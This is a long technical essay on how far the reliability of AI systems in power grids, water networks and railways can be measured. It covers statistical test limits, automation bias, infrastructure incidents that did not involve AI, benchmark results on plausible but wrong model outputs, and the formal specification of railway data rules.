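Suppose each decision fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ, a formula that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use to show how quickly testing becomes impractical. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

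(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, n is 29,956 trials without a failure. By the same rule, showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour takes about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years.

The grid adviser makes twelve decisions an hour, or 30,000 in 104 days. An operator could run it in shadow mode for that long, recording its advice without using it, to gather evidence for the one-in-10,000 limit. But that limit allows 0.0012 errors an hour, which is 120 times the SIL 1 limit. Showing that the adviser meets the SIL 1 limit would take 34 years.

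If the software fails once during the test and nobody changes it, the requirement rises from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. If somebody fixes the fault, the count strictly speaking restarts at zero, because the repair may have introduced another. Repairs also bring diminishing gains, since frequent faults show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the same kind of trend for six experimental programs. Finding just the last bug that must be removed to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

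A system that makes few decisions in service is an exception, because a short test can cover many years' worth of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to reach their target, but one with one input a day needs only 1.32 years. They set slow systems aside because their subject was real-time control. Many infrastructure planning tasks are that slow, including day-ahead generation schedules and railway timetables.

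Computing time need not prevent testing, even for the five-minute adviser. The 3 × 10⁸ hours contain 3.6 billion dispatches, and if a simulator and the AI together took a tenth of a second on each, a thousand computers would finish in just over four days. But the operator would need 3.6 billion independent, realistic grid situations, and a year of history contains only 105,120. Somebody also has to mark the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their paper after 20 years and concluded that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt now concerned the test equipment and the oracle that marks the results.

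Formally specifiable tasks have an advantage here because the checker can check billions of answers. But it checks them only against the specification, so it would never check a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the length of a station platform.

### What the 30,000 trials assume

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in service, that the oracle is right, and that nothing important changes afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions very demanding even for modest targets, and the 104-day trial would probably break several of them. Demand at 10:05 is nearly the same as at 10:00, so 30,000 consecutive dispatches contain far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. A trial that starts in May ends before the first cold evening. If the supplier updates the model in June, the earlier results are for a version the operator no longer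 uses.

Airliners are approved without a 34,000-year wait because engineers combine test results with knowledge of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, n failure-free hours justify only about even odds of another n. If engineers have examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours can support an expectation of roughly 10n more. A manufacturer can then start with a small fleet. If that fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and the first year's experience helps to justify the next.

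Bloomfield and Rushby think this depth of understanding is currently infeasible for machine-learned components. That is a good reason to set the strictest target for the checker, which engineers can read and sometimes prove correct, and a looser one for the AI. The AI's target still matters, because an AI that fails more often gives the checker more dangerous answers to catch.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, because the evidence available for a nuclear protection system of a few lines of code is very different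 from that for a large air traffic system. They also found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what reliability its recommended practices deliver. A software SIL is therefore better evidence of careful development than of the program's failure rate.

### Why plausible errors cost more than visible ones

Functional safety separates dangerous failures that the equipment itself detects from those that stay hidden until a test or an accident. If hidden failures occur in a single device at rate λ and it is tested every τ hours, the average probability that it has already failed when somebody needs it is about λτ/2. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, the probability is about 0.0044, in the SIL 2 band. A monthly test lowers it to about 0.00037, in the SIL 3 band, because people find failures sooner, although the device fails just as often.

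A plausible but wrong output is like a hidden failure for which no test is scheduled. If an AI proposes a slightly wrong setting for a protective relay, which disconnects a faulty line, and a reviewer accepts it, the error may go unnoticed for years, until the relay fails to clear a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves an aircraft fleet's long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. That benefit depends on somebody noticing the faults.

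An AI's errors are more dangerous when many sites run copies of it, because the sites can fail together. If the operators of fifty pumping stations each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of mishandling a storm, losing two stations on the same night is unlikely, and losing all fifty is practically impossible. If all fifty instead use the same AI, with the same error rate and the same misleading forecast, the expected number of failures is still 0.05, but there can now be a one-in-1,000 chance of losing every station at once. Utilities usually keep enough spare capacity to cover one or two failures, not fifty. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that minor risks may become intolerable when AI replicates them on a vast scale.

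They also draw on the "normal accidents" school of safety research, which attributes runaway accidents to complex interactions and tight coupling. A tightly coupled system has little slack between its parts, so a failure can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Operators usually have a few hours to react to a wrong tank level, but may have only minutes to react to an overloaded transmission line.

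Some harm also cannot be undone. A railway can withdraw a bad timetable, so a low error rate with quick correction may be adequate. But a grid company that destroys a large transformer may wait a year or more for another, so it has to check any action that could destroy one before taking it.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Many proposed deployments rely on a person to catch the AI's errors. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, give reason to doubt that this works. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, participants with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments,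 which were always right, participants followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time.

Expertise helps people catch an AI's errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced 46 per cent.

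Neither experiment took place in a grid or railway control room, so their percentages should not be used directly in a safety calculation, but they do indicate the scale of the problem. If reviewers accepted half of the grid adviser's 105 wrong dispatches, about 52 a year would get through, whereas the calculation above requires a checker that misses fewer than one in 1,200 of them. Reviewing 96 dispatches in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them good, also encourages a person to accept them.

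### Three failures without AI

Faulty software and data that looked normal or valid have already harmed infrastructure. The following incidents did not involve AI. As analogies, they can help show how such errors get past people and backup systems, but they are not evidence of how often an AI would make them.

Shortly after 2 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stalled in the Ohio control room of the power company FirstEnergy. According to the final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the operators' screens stayed on, but no new alarms appeared and nothing warned the staff that the alarm system had stopped. Over the next two hours, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Another utility phoned about trouble on one line, but the FirstEnergy operators had no alarm to match it. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures cascaded, and about 50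 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Poor tree-trimming and weak planning also contributed, but without alarms the operators lost time in which they might have shed some load and contained the damage.

The British air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 began with a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan was in a valid format, but two waypoints on the route shared the code DVL, one at Deauville in Normandy and the other at Devils Lake in North Dakota. The flight-planning software at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, confused them while working out the British part of the route. It could not resolve the contradiction, so it shut down rather than pass doubtful data to controllers. The backup also shut down because it ran the same software and received the same plan, a common-cause failure. Staff had to process flight plans by hand, and cancellations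 and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers.

NATS reported that the software had previously handled more than 15 million flight plans. Under the rule of three (3/n), 15 million plans without a failure support, at most, a claim of fewer than one failure in five million. At roughly three million plans a year, a failure every couple of years would have been consistent with that record. The software stopped visibly, so the failure caused disruption rather than a collision.

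*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* records that in 2019, at La Milesse on the high-speed line from Paris to Rennes, a TGV ran at 165 km/h through a turnout, where trains change tracks. The limit there was 100 km/h. Sideways force rises with the square of speed, so the force on the turnout was about 2.7 times what it would have been at the limit. The train was running under ETCS, which can enforce only the speed limits in its data. The incident led to the French investigators' recommendation on formal-proof tools. The paper also mentions a similar, more recent case from its own project, in which the checking tools rejected a generated scenario that had valid syntax but an illegal meaning.

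### The comparison with present performance

Trained staff and conventional software were responsible for all three incidents, which supports the objection that strict targets ask too much, and that an AI should only have to do better than present practice. Littlewood and Strigini accepted a version of this in 1993, writing that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk because human surgery is quite failure-prone. Official claims of extreme safety also deserve some scepticism. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as regulators require are "so often wrong".

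The objection is strongest where AI supports a fallible human judgement, the later safeguards stay in place and people can reverse a mistake. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors*, made such a comparison with 26 British family doctors and 20 prescribing scenarios. Computer advice changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1 per cent of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2 per cent, a net gain of about 8 per cent. Judging the system only by its new errors would have meant rejecting it even though it helped. A comparison also has to weigh severity, because the result would still be bad if the new errors were much more dangerous than the old ones.

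Testing whether an AI matches human error rates is also feasible. If experienced dispatchers make a serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions, about 3,000 independent trials without a serious mistake are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an AI does no worse. An operator could collect these trials in shadow mode, but would have to spread them across different seasons and conditions.

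The argument fails where AI would replace something much more reliable than a person. A railway interlocking that engineers have proved correct does not make one mistake in 1,000, so replacing it with an AI that only matched a good signaller would make errors much more likely. The argument is also weak where one model serves many sites, because two systems with the same average error rate can make very different numbers of errors on their worst days.

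Public tolerance may be stricter still. Bloomfield and Rushby report that human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough for driverless cars, because even 320 deaths a year in Germany, down from about 3,200, would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which would make cars about as safe as airliners, or safer.

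A fair comparison also has to use the whole existing system as its baseline. A dispatcher works with a conventional solver, alarms, and colleagues at neighbouring utilities who call when something looks odd, and the AI has to improve on all of these combined. An operator that has never counted its current errors will have to do so first.

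## Measuring how often AI gives wrong answers that look right

An operator can get a first idea of an AI's error rate from published tests before paying for its own trial. Two tests from autumn 2026 come close to infrastructure work, one on power networks and the other on PLC programs. Newer models have since overtaken the models tested, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of error AI makes than to how often a current model would make them.

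### Questions about power networks

For *PS-HalluBench* (2026), Chowdhury, Rahman and Li wrote 200 questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories, and gave them to ten language models. The models had to do every calculation without tools. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had produced each one, and agreed on 97.85 per cent of them before discussing the rest.

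Overall, 39.35 per cent of the answers were correct. That average includes several small models that few operators would consider, one of them with three billion parameters. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 73.5 per cent.

| Category | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating quantities and best decisions | 31% | 60% |
| Stating how a network is connected | 30% | 70% |
| Finding violated limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
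| Judging whether a premise is true | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Judging whether there is enough information | 58.75% | 87.5% |

A typical question about limits describes a network of six buses (junctions where lines, generators and loads meet) and asks which voltages are out of range. The model has to solve a set of nonlinear equations to find the voltages, then compare them with the limits. It got no credit if it missed a violation, reported one that did not exist or named the wrong component. The published score combines these errors, although they have very different consequences for an operator, because a missed violation is an unsafe acceptance and an invented one is a false rejection.

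Ordinary power-flow software solves such a network in a fraction of a second, so the low scores are a strong reason not to use a language model on its own as a checker. They matter less if the model only proposes answers for the software to check.

The questions with missing information show most clearly how a wrong answer can look right. One gives the voltages at the two ends of a lossless line as 1.00 and 1.01 times the nominal value, and asks which way the active power flows. It is tempting to say that it flows from the higher voltage to the lower. But the power on such a line is

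P = V₁V₂ sin(δ₁ − δ₂) / X,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages, X is the line's reactance and δ₁ and δ₂ are the phase angles at its ends. The direction depends on the angles, which the question leaves out, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. Across the ten models, 78 per cent of answers were right when a question contained enough information, but only 41 per cent when it did not. The prompts did not encourage the models to decline, and an operator who added such an instruction might get better results.

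### What tools change

Chowdhury and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 verified connection data, which is some of the help it would have in a control room. Thirty of the 40 questions about connections had relied on its memory of standard test networks. With the data, its score on all 40 rose from 70 to 97.5 per cent. The second figure is more relevant because no control room would rely on a model's memory of its network, but one wrong answer in 40 is still far too many for a switching plan that nobody checks.

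A separate experiment used 40 new problems about where to connect up to three small generators on a local power network to reduce losses while keeping voltages close to nominal. GPT-5.4 found the best placement in 20 per cent of cases without help. The researchers then let it submit ten proposals to a power-flow solver, which calculated the voltages, losses and violations for each. The model succeeded in 42.5 per cent of cases when it submitted all ten in one batch, and in 70 per cent when it submitted them two at a time and saw the results after each round.

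The researchers also tried simpler methods with the same solver. Random search found the best placement 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 without the solver. A simple rule based on loads and network position found it 55 per cent of the time. The rule took 0.024 seconds per problem, while the model's five rounds took more than seven minutes. However, the rule's placements were on average 22 per cent worse than the optimum, compared with 3 per cent for the model's. Even the largest problem had just 2,278 possible placements, and at the solver's speed a computer could probably try them all in seconds. Operators should include simple conventional methods like these in their own tests, because they may make the AI unnecessary.

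Tools also introduce errors of their own. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that runs simulations to assess requests to connect generators and large loads to the grid. With DeepSeek-V3, an older model, the agent extracted the details of the request correctly in all 50 test scenarios but chose the right tool in only 84 per cent. When a solver correctly answers the wrong question, the result looks just as authoritative as the one the engineer needed. Tests of such a system therefore have to check the AI's choice of tool and the inputs it supplied, as well as the final number.

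### PLC programs in a simulated plant

PLCWorld, the simulated plant in which a lift rose without its workpiece, contains 100 tasks. Kim and colleagues tested each task under several conditions, for a total of 473, varying details such as starting positions and equipment speed within the ranges that the task description allowed. In one task, a gripper may take 0.10 to 0.20 seconds to close. A fixed wait of 0.15 seconds before the lift would be long enough for a gripper that closed in 0.12 seconds but not for one that took 0.18, so a test at a single speed could easily miss the fault.

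Six models each wrote three programs per task, without being able to run or correct them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 per cent of easy cases, which involve one basic function, and 84.09 per cent of medium ones, which link several steps of one job. It succeeded in 24.51 per cent of hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. The need to coordinate these jobs is a likely cause of the drop, but the hard tasks also involve many more signals. Hard motion-control tasks average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with nine for the easy ones. Few of the failures were due to slowness, because doubling the time allowed for completion changed no model's overall success rate by more than 1.4 percentage points.

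Before each simulation, a basic check confirmed that the program was readable, declared the right signals and did not overwrite its own inputs. Three programs for each task, run under all 473 conditions, gave GPT-5.5 1,419 cases, of which 1,393 passed this check. They ended as follows:

| | No safety violation seen | Safety violation seen |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 873 | 16 |
| Task not completed | 289 | 215 |

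In total, 520 of the 1,393 cases, or 37.33 per cent, failed the task, broke a safety rule or both. This is a useful measure of wrong answers that look right, because it counts only programs that had passed a first screening. The screening was much weaker than formal verification, so the figure is weak evidence of how well verification works. A compiler offers little more protection. AutoPLC, a workflow in which GPT-5.5 revises its program after compiler errors, produced code that an industrial compiler accepted for 94 tasks, and 179 of the resulting 452 cases still went wrong.

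The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. Among cases that passed the check, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a lower failure rate than GPT-5.5, at 30.68 per cent, but nearly 18 per cent of its cases did not pass. Out of all 1,419 cases, GPT-5.5 completed the task without a violation in 61.5 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57.2 per cent. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash caused fewer safety violations, 174 against 231, and may be the better choice if the operator can easily discard an unreadable program and ask for another.

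Nobody has compared the simulated plant with measurements from real equipment. Kim and colleagues compared their method of running the programs with an independent one, and the two agreed on success and safety in all 5,570 paired cases. This agreement rules out many software errors in the test, but not errors in the plant model, which both methods used.

### When the code and its checks share a mistake

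GPT-5.5 also generated the Agents4PLC program that never released its workpiece. The workflow had the model derive the properties to be verified from the task description, without seeing the code. This separation did not help, because the model misread the same sentence twice. Both times it took input X22, which confirms receipt of the workpiece, to mean that the receiver was ready for it.

The model checker could not catch the mistake because it had no plant model and allowed X22 to turn on at any time. In the simulated plant, the program waited for X22 until the end of the test under all three conditions. It broke no safety rule while waiting, so a test that counted only safety violations would also have passed it.

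Most failures in this workflow did not come from shared mistakes. Agents4PLC verified its properties for only 11 of the 100 tasks, and the programs for those tasks succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, with no safety violations. All three failures came from the program that waited for X22. Verification timed out for 69 tasks, and those programs succeeded in only 148 of 354 cases. Not all of the difference can be credited to verification, since a task that a model checker can finish in two minutes is probably also easier to program. But the comparison suggests that operators should reject a program when its verification times out, whereas the workflow in this test still submitted it.

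None of the four workflows that Kim and colleagues adapted gave a consistent improvement over asking GPT-5.5 once, although all used more computation.

### Consistency and guessing in newer models

More recent tests on general tasks give some idea of what has improved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group.

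These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The drop in the score is more informative than its level, because infrastructure tasks often repeat the same request thousands of times with small changes, which makes the stricter score closer to what an operator needs. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An operator who wants a model to read scanned wiring diagrams or photographs of gauges should test that step separately.

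Some published scores count a problem as solved if any one of several attempts is right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 per cent of the problems in every corrected set at least once in four tries. Its single-try average was close to 90 per cent on all but one set. For most uses the single-try average is the fairer figure, since a person with four different answers doesn't know which to trust. Formally specifiable tasks are partly an exception, because a sound checker can pick out an acceptable answer. But if the checker has gaps, each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

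A model can also be consistent and still guess when it lacks the information. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions, 3,000 of them in the version that its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model answers correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined).

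A high hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that most answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that, at the test's launch in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. It was wrong on about 41 per cent of all questions (0.88 × 47) and declined about 6 per cent. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39 per cent correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent.

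Guessing has since become less common in some models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In the firm's later results, on its *All evaluations* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68 per cent of answers correct. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the overall index, which penalises wrong answers, with 54 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 46. The questions test recall of facts in fields such as law and medicine, so these rates do not apply directly to a dispatch problem.

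### Designing a test for one's own task

A water company that wants an AI to draft overnight pumping schedules has to build its own test, because no published score measures how often those schedules would empty a tank in the company's network.

The company can create test cases from its own records and hydraulic model, and should keep them from the AI and its supplier. Otherwise the AI may do well because it has already seen the answers. Kim and colleagues withheld their reference programs, scoring code and exact test conditions from the models, and Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions. Once engineers have used a case to improve the prompt, they should remove it from the test. The same goes for cases used by systems like Shamseldein's, which turns the agent's failures into lessons for later prompts.

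Many schedules may be acceptable for the same night, so the company should not mark the AI against a single reference schedule. It can instead run each of the AI's schedules through the hydraulic simulator and check the tank levels, pressures and pump starts. The reference schedule is still useful for showing that the case has a solution.

The scoring also needs to be tested. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on a correct program for every task, another 72 correct programs that worked in different ways, and 542 programs with deliberate faults. It accepted every correct program and detected the intended fault in each faulty one under at least one condition. Four practitioners also reviewed the task descriptions, and the researchers revised 18 of the 100 as a result.

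Such care is worthwhile because mistakes in answer keys are common. When experts examined apparent model errors for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*, they found that 63 per cent were errors in the benchmarks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from a well-known exam for AI had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. These errors mostly made the models look worse than they were, but a wrong answer can also match a faulty key and be marked right. Engineers should therefore review a sample of the schedules that passed as well as those that failed. If the company scores the test with the checker it will use in operation, this review is its only chance to find requirements that the checker omits.

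Rare conditions need more cases than their frequency would suggest. Suppose the company tests 500 ordinary nights and 500 nights with a heatwave, a burst main or a failed pump. The AI produces 5 bad schedules in the first group and 60 in the second, error rates of 1 and 12 per cent. If difficult nights make up 2 per cent of the year, the expected overall rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 12% = 1.22%.

The simple average of the test, 6.5 per cent, would overstate the yearly number of errors. The weighted total, 1.22 per cent, would not show on its own how badly the AI performs when the company most needs it, so the company should report the rate for each group as well.

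It should also ask the AI for several schedules in each case, using the same settings as in operation. If 200 cases with five attempts each produce 20 bad schedules, the error rate is 2 per cent, whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in a few cases. If 20 cases fail once each, the errors are probably random, and a second attempt would often expose them by giving a different answer. If four cases fail every time, the AI probably has a systematic error, which asking again will only repeat. In PLCWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall success rate ranged from 49.3 to 56.0 per cent across three sets of programs, so a single run can be misleading even for a large test.

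The company should count task failures and safety violations separately, as in the table for GPT-5.5, because a schedule can waste electricity without endangering anyone, or meet its cost target while draining the firefighting reserve. It should make both counts before and after the checker rejects the bad schedules it can detect. The counts before checking show how much work the checker has to do, and the counts after checking show how much danger remains.

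Some cases should leave out a reading that the AI needs or include a false one. An AI that asks for the missing reading deserves a better score than one that invents it. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining scores zero, then answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is positive only when

p > c / (1 + c).

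With c = 1, as in Artificial Analysis' index at its launch, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If the company considers that a bad schedule does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, the AI should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right. The company can use this score to choose between models, but it still needs the separate counts to judge safety.

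Finally, each rate needs a confidence interval. GPT-5.4 found the violated limits in 25 of 40 questions, or 62.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 47 to 76 per cent. Related cases widen the interval. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.65 per cent of its 1,419 PLCWorld cases, and if these were independent, the interval would be about 60 to 65 per cent. But one misunderstanding can make a program fail under every condition, so Kim and colleagues resampled whole tasks rather than single cases and got an interval of 55 to 70 per cent. By this measure, the 1,419 cases carried about as much information as 170 independent ones.

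The water company faces the same problem if it takes 30 test nights from one heatwave. It would learn more by taking a few nights from each of several summers. Even if the cases were independent, by the rule of three, 300 schedules without a safety violation would support only the claim that fewer than one in 100 schedules has one. The company should also keep enough unused cases to repeat the test when the supplier releases a new version of the AI.

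## Writing the specification and checking that it is the right one

The water company's test and every later check depend on the rules somebody wrote down. Donaldson concludes that reviewing and testing specifications is more important than ever now that AI writes proofs. ARIA likewise expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will have to audit both.

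### From a hazard to a rule

Engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent. For the pump in the river tunnel, one hazard is that water reaches the rails, and another is that the pump burns out by running against a closed valve. They turn each hazard into a requirement in plain language: the pump must start promptly when the water is high, and it must never run unless the outlet valve is open. To formalise these requirements, somebody has to choose numbers for "promptly" and "high":

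level ≥ 60 cm at time t ⇒ the pump is running by t + 2 seconds

outlet valve not confirmed open ⇒ the pump is off

No program can obey both rules when the water is high and the valve is stuck, although each rule looks sensible alone. A solver can find such conflicts by searching for a situation in which no output satisfies every rule. An engineer then has to decide what should happen, perhaps keeping the pump off, sounding an alarm and stopping the trains.

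The next step is to state what the rules assume about the plant. Suppose the rails lie at 80 cm, the sensor may read 2 cm too low, the pump needs 10 seconds after starting to reach full flow, and the water rises by at most half a centimetre per second. In the worst case, the water reaches

60 + 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 68 cm

before the pump is at full flow. But if a storm makes it rise by 2 cm per second, it reaches 86 cm and floods the rails, even though the program has met its specification. The rate of rise therefore belongs in the specification along with the two-second limit, as does a note of who measured it and when.

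Finally, engineers test the specification much as they would a program. They check that it accepts cases they know to be good and rejects copies of those cases with deliberate faults. They also look for rules that hold only because nothing triggers them. For example, "No train exceeds the limit on the bridge" is true of any line without a bridge, so a pass on such a line is no evidence that the rule works.

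### CLEARSY's five-metre rule

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, a progress report from July 2026, describes these steps in a railway project called ValidAItion. CLEARSY uses Anthropic's Claude to draft rules about track data, then uses its own existing solver to apply them to databases from a train simulator. The project starts from the published European specifications for train control, whose writers have already turned many hazards into requirements.

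One requirement concerns balises, the beacons between the rails that send data to passing trains. They are often in groups, and two balises of the same group must lie at least 5 metres apart. This gives the antenna under a train time to finish reading one before it reaches the next. At 300 km/h, a train covers 5 metres in 0.06 seconds. In simplified form, the rule is:

for any balises a and b in the same group and on the same edge, with a before b, position(b) − position(a) ≥ 5 m.

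An edge is a stretch of track between two nodes of the network, such as two junctions. The solver tests every such pair and lists any that are too close. Testing them all takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database.

The rule only compares balises "on the same edge" because the database measures positions from the start of each edge, so subtracting positions on different edges gives a meaningless number. If one balise lies a metre before a junction and the next a metre after it, they are only 2 metres apart, but the rule does not compare them. CLEARSY has not yet written the check that follows the track from one edge to the next.

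The condition "a before b" saves the solver from testing each pair twice. But if an engineer writes it as "position(a) is strictly less than position(b)", the rule skips two balises recorded at the same point, which is the worst possible violation. Ordering the balises by identification number instead avoids this.

Unit errors can also make a specification wrong. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so a rule requiring a five-metre gap must use 500. Using 5 would require a gap of only five centimetres. Some early drafts of the project's distance rules contained unscaled values or the wrong type of data, and they failed until somebody corrected them.

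### How much of the rulebook the rules cover

CLEARSY's catalogue contains 147 rules from four of the European specifications. Only 43 can be checked from the track data that the project extracts.

| Subject | Rules | Checkable from the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No, this needs a full decoder |
| Behaviour of the train's computer | 30 | No, this needs a simulation of that computer |
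| Operating procedures | 19 | No, the track data do not contain them |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, the encoding equipment and a separate test campaign cover this |

By July 2026, CLEARSY had formalised 22 of the 43 checkable rules, which are 15 per cent of the whole catalogue. It had also formalised 60 rules from outside the catalogue, such as a ban on overlapping platforms, so the total of 82 is a poor guide to how much of the catalogue it had covered.

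The figure of 147 may also be too low, because Claude helped to extract the catalogue from the specifications, and any clause it missed would be absent from both the rules and the total. CLEARSY's reviewers therefore have to compare the catalogue with the original documents, and an operator that uses AI to compile its own requirements should do the same.

### Planted faults and rules with nothing to test

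To test the first 42 rules, CLEARSY made a station database with deliberate violations. Twenty-eight rules passed, seven each detected one of the deliberate violations, and seven had nothing to test. The run took about five minutes.

The 28 passes show only that those rules raised no false alarm on this database. A rule that a typing error had made impossible to break would also have passed. Only seven of the 42 rules caught a fault, and the five-metre rule is not one of them. CLEARSY could strengthen the test with little extra work by planting at least one violation of every rule and adding cases close to the limit. For the five-metre rule, these could be pairs 4.99 and 5.00 metres apart, two balises at the same point, and a pair on either side of a junction, which would expose the known gap.

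One of the seven rules with nothing to test limited the length of loops, which are cables that transmit to trains along a stretch of track. The database had no loops, so in ordinary logic the rule was true. Many checkers would have reported a pass, but CLEARSY's solver reports "NONE", so the engineers know to find a database that contains loops.

It is harder to tell whether a program ever triggers a rule. One established technique is to replace the rule's conclusion with something impossible and check the rule again. Suppose a model checker confirms that "whenever input 7 is on, the alarm sounds". An engineer changes this to "whenever input 7 is on, 1 = 2". If the new rule also passes, input 7 never turns on in the model, so the original result is no evidence that the alarm works.

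CLEARSY has also run three rules on a small training scenario with a single track, three signals and six balises, and all three passed. The databases are CLEARSY's own demonstration and training material, so the project has not yet shown what the rules would find on a customer's railway.

Known-good cases can reveal mistakes in the source documents as well as in the rules. Donaldson's group found this with SPIR-V, a language for programs that run on graphics processors. Its official text was unreliable about which programs were valid, so the group wrote a small formal model and compared it with the text, several test suites, an existing validation tool and the judgement of experts at Google. Every disagreement pointed to a mistake in at least one of them. The work led to fixes in the tests and the tool, and to simpler rules that became part of the official specification. A railway could check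 its rules against lines that have run safely for years. If a rule rejects forty places on such a line, the rule is probably wrong, but the engineers should first rule out a real fault that has not yet caused a problem.

### What the language model got wrong, and who looks for it

Some of Claude's errors were easy to detect, such as using a look-up function with the wrong number of inputs. Others were plausible. Claude confused positions along one edge with positions along the whole track, and it wrote balise-distance rules broader than the requirement. Confusing the positions can produce a rule that runs normally but gives the wrong answer. Suppose an edge is 997 metres long, with one balise at 996 metres and the next one metre into the following edge. They are 2 metres apart, but subtracting their positions gives 995, which would easily pass a minimum-distance check.

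In the best-documented rejection, the generated scenario had valid syntax, but the simulator refused to load it because it lacked two checksums, numbers for confirming that a file is intact. This shows that the loading check works, but a missing checksum causes an obvious failure, so the rejection is little evidence of how well the arrangement catches subtle errors.

CLEARSY relies on human reviewers to catch the subtle errors. It normally requires an engineer other than the designer to review each rule, and the project extends this requirement to Claude's work.

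| Item to review | Reviewer | Example of a reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The list linking clauses to rules | Signalling engineer and B specialist | It omits or misreads a clause |
| Draft rules | B specialist | The rule is broader or narrower than the clause |
| Definitions for looking up data | B specialist | They mix up the two kinds of position |
| Auxiliary calculations | B specialist | A calculation stops one step early |
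| Databases from the simulator | Signalling engineer | Nobody knows where the data came from |
| Data after conversion for the solver | Engineer responsible for the conversion software | The conversion changed something |
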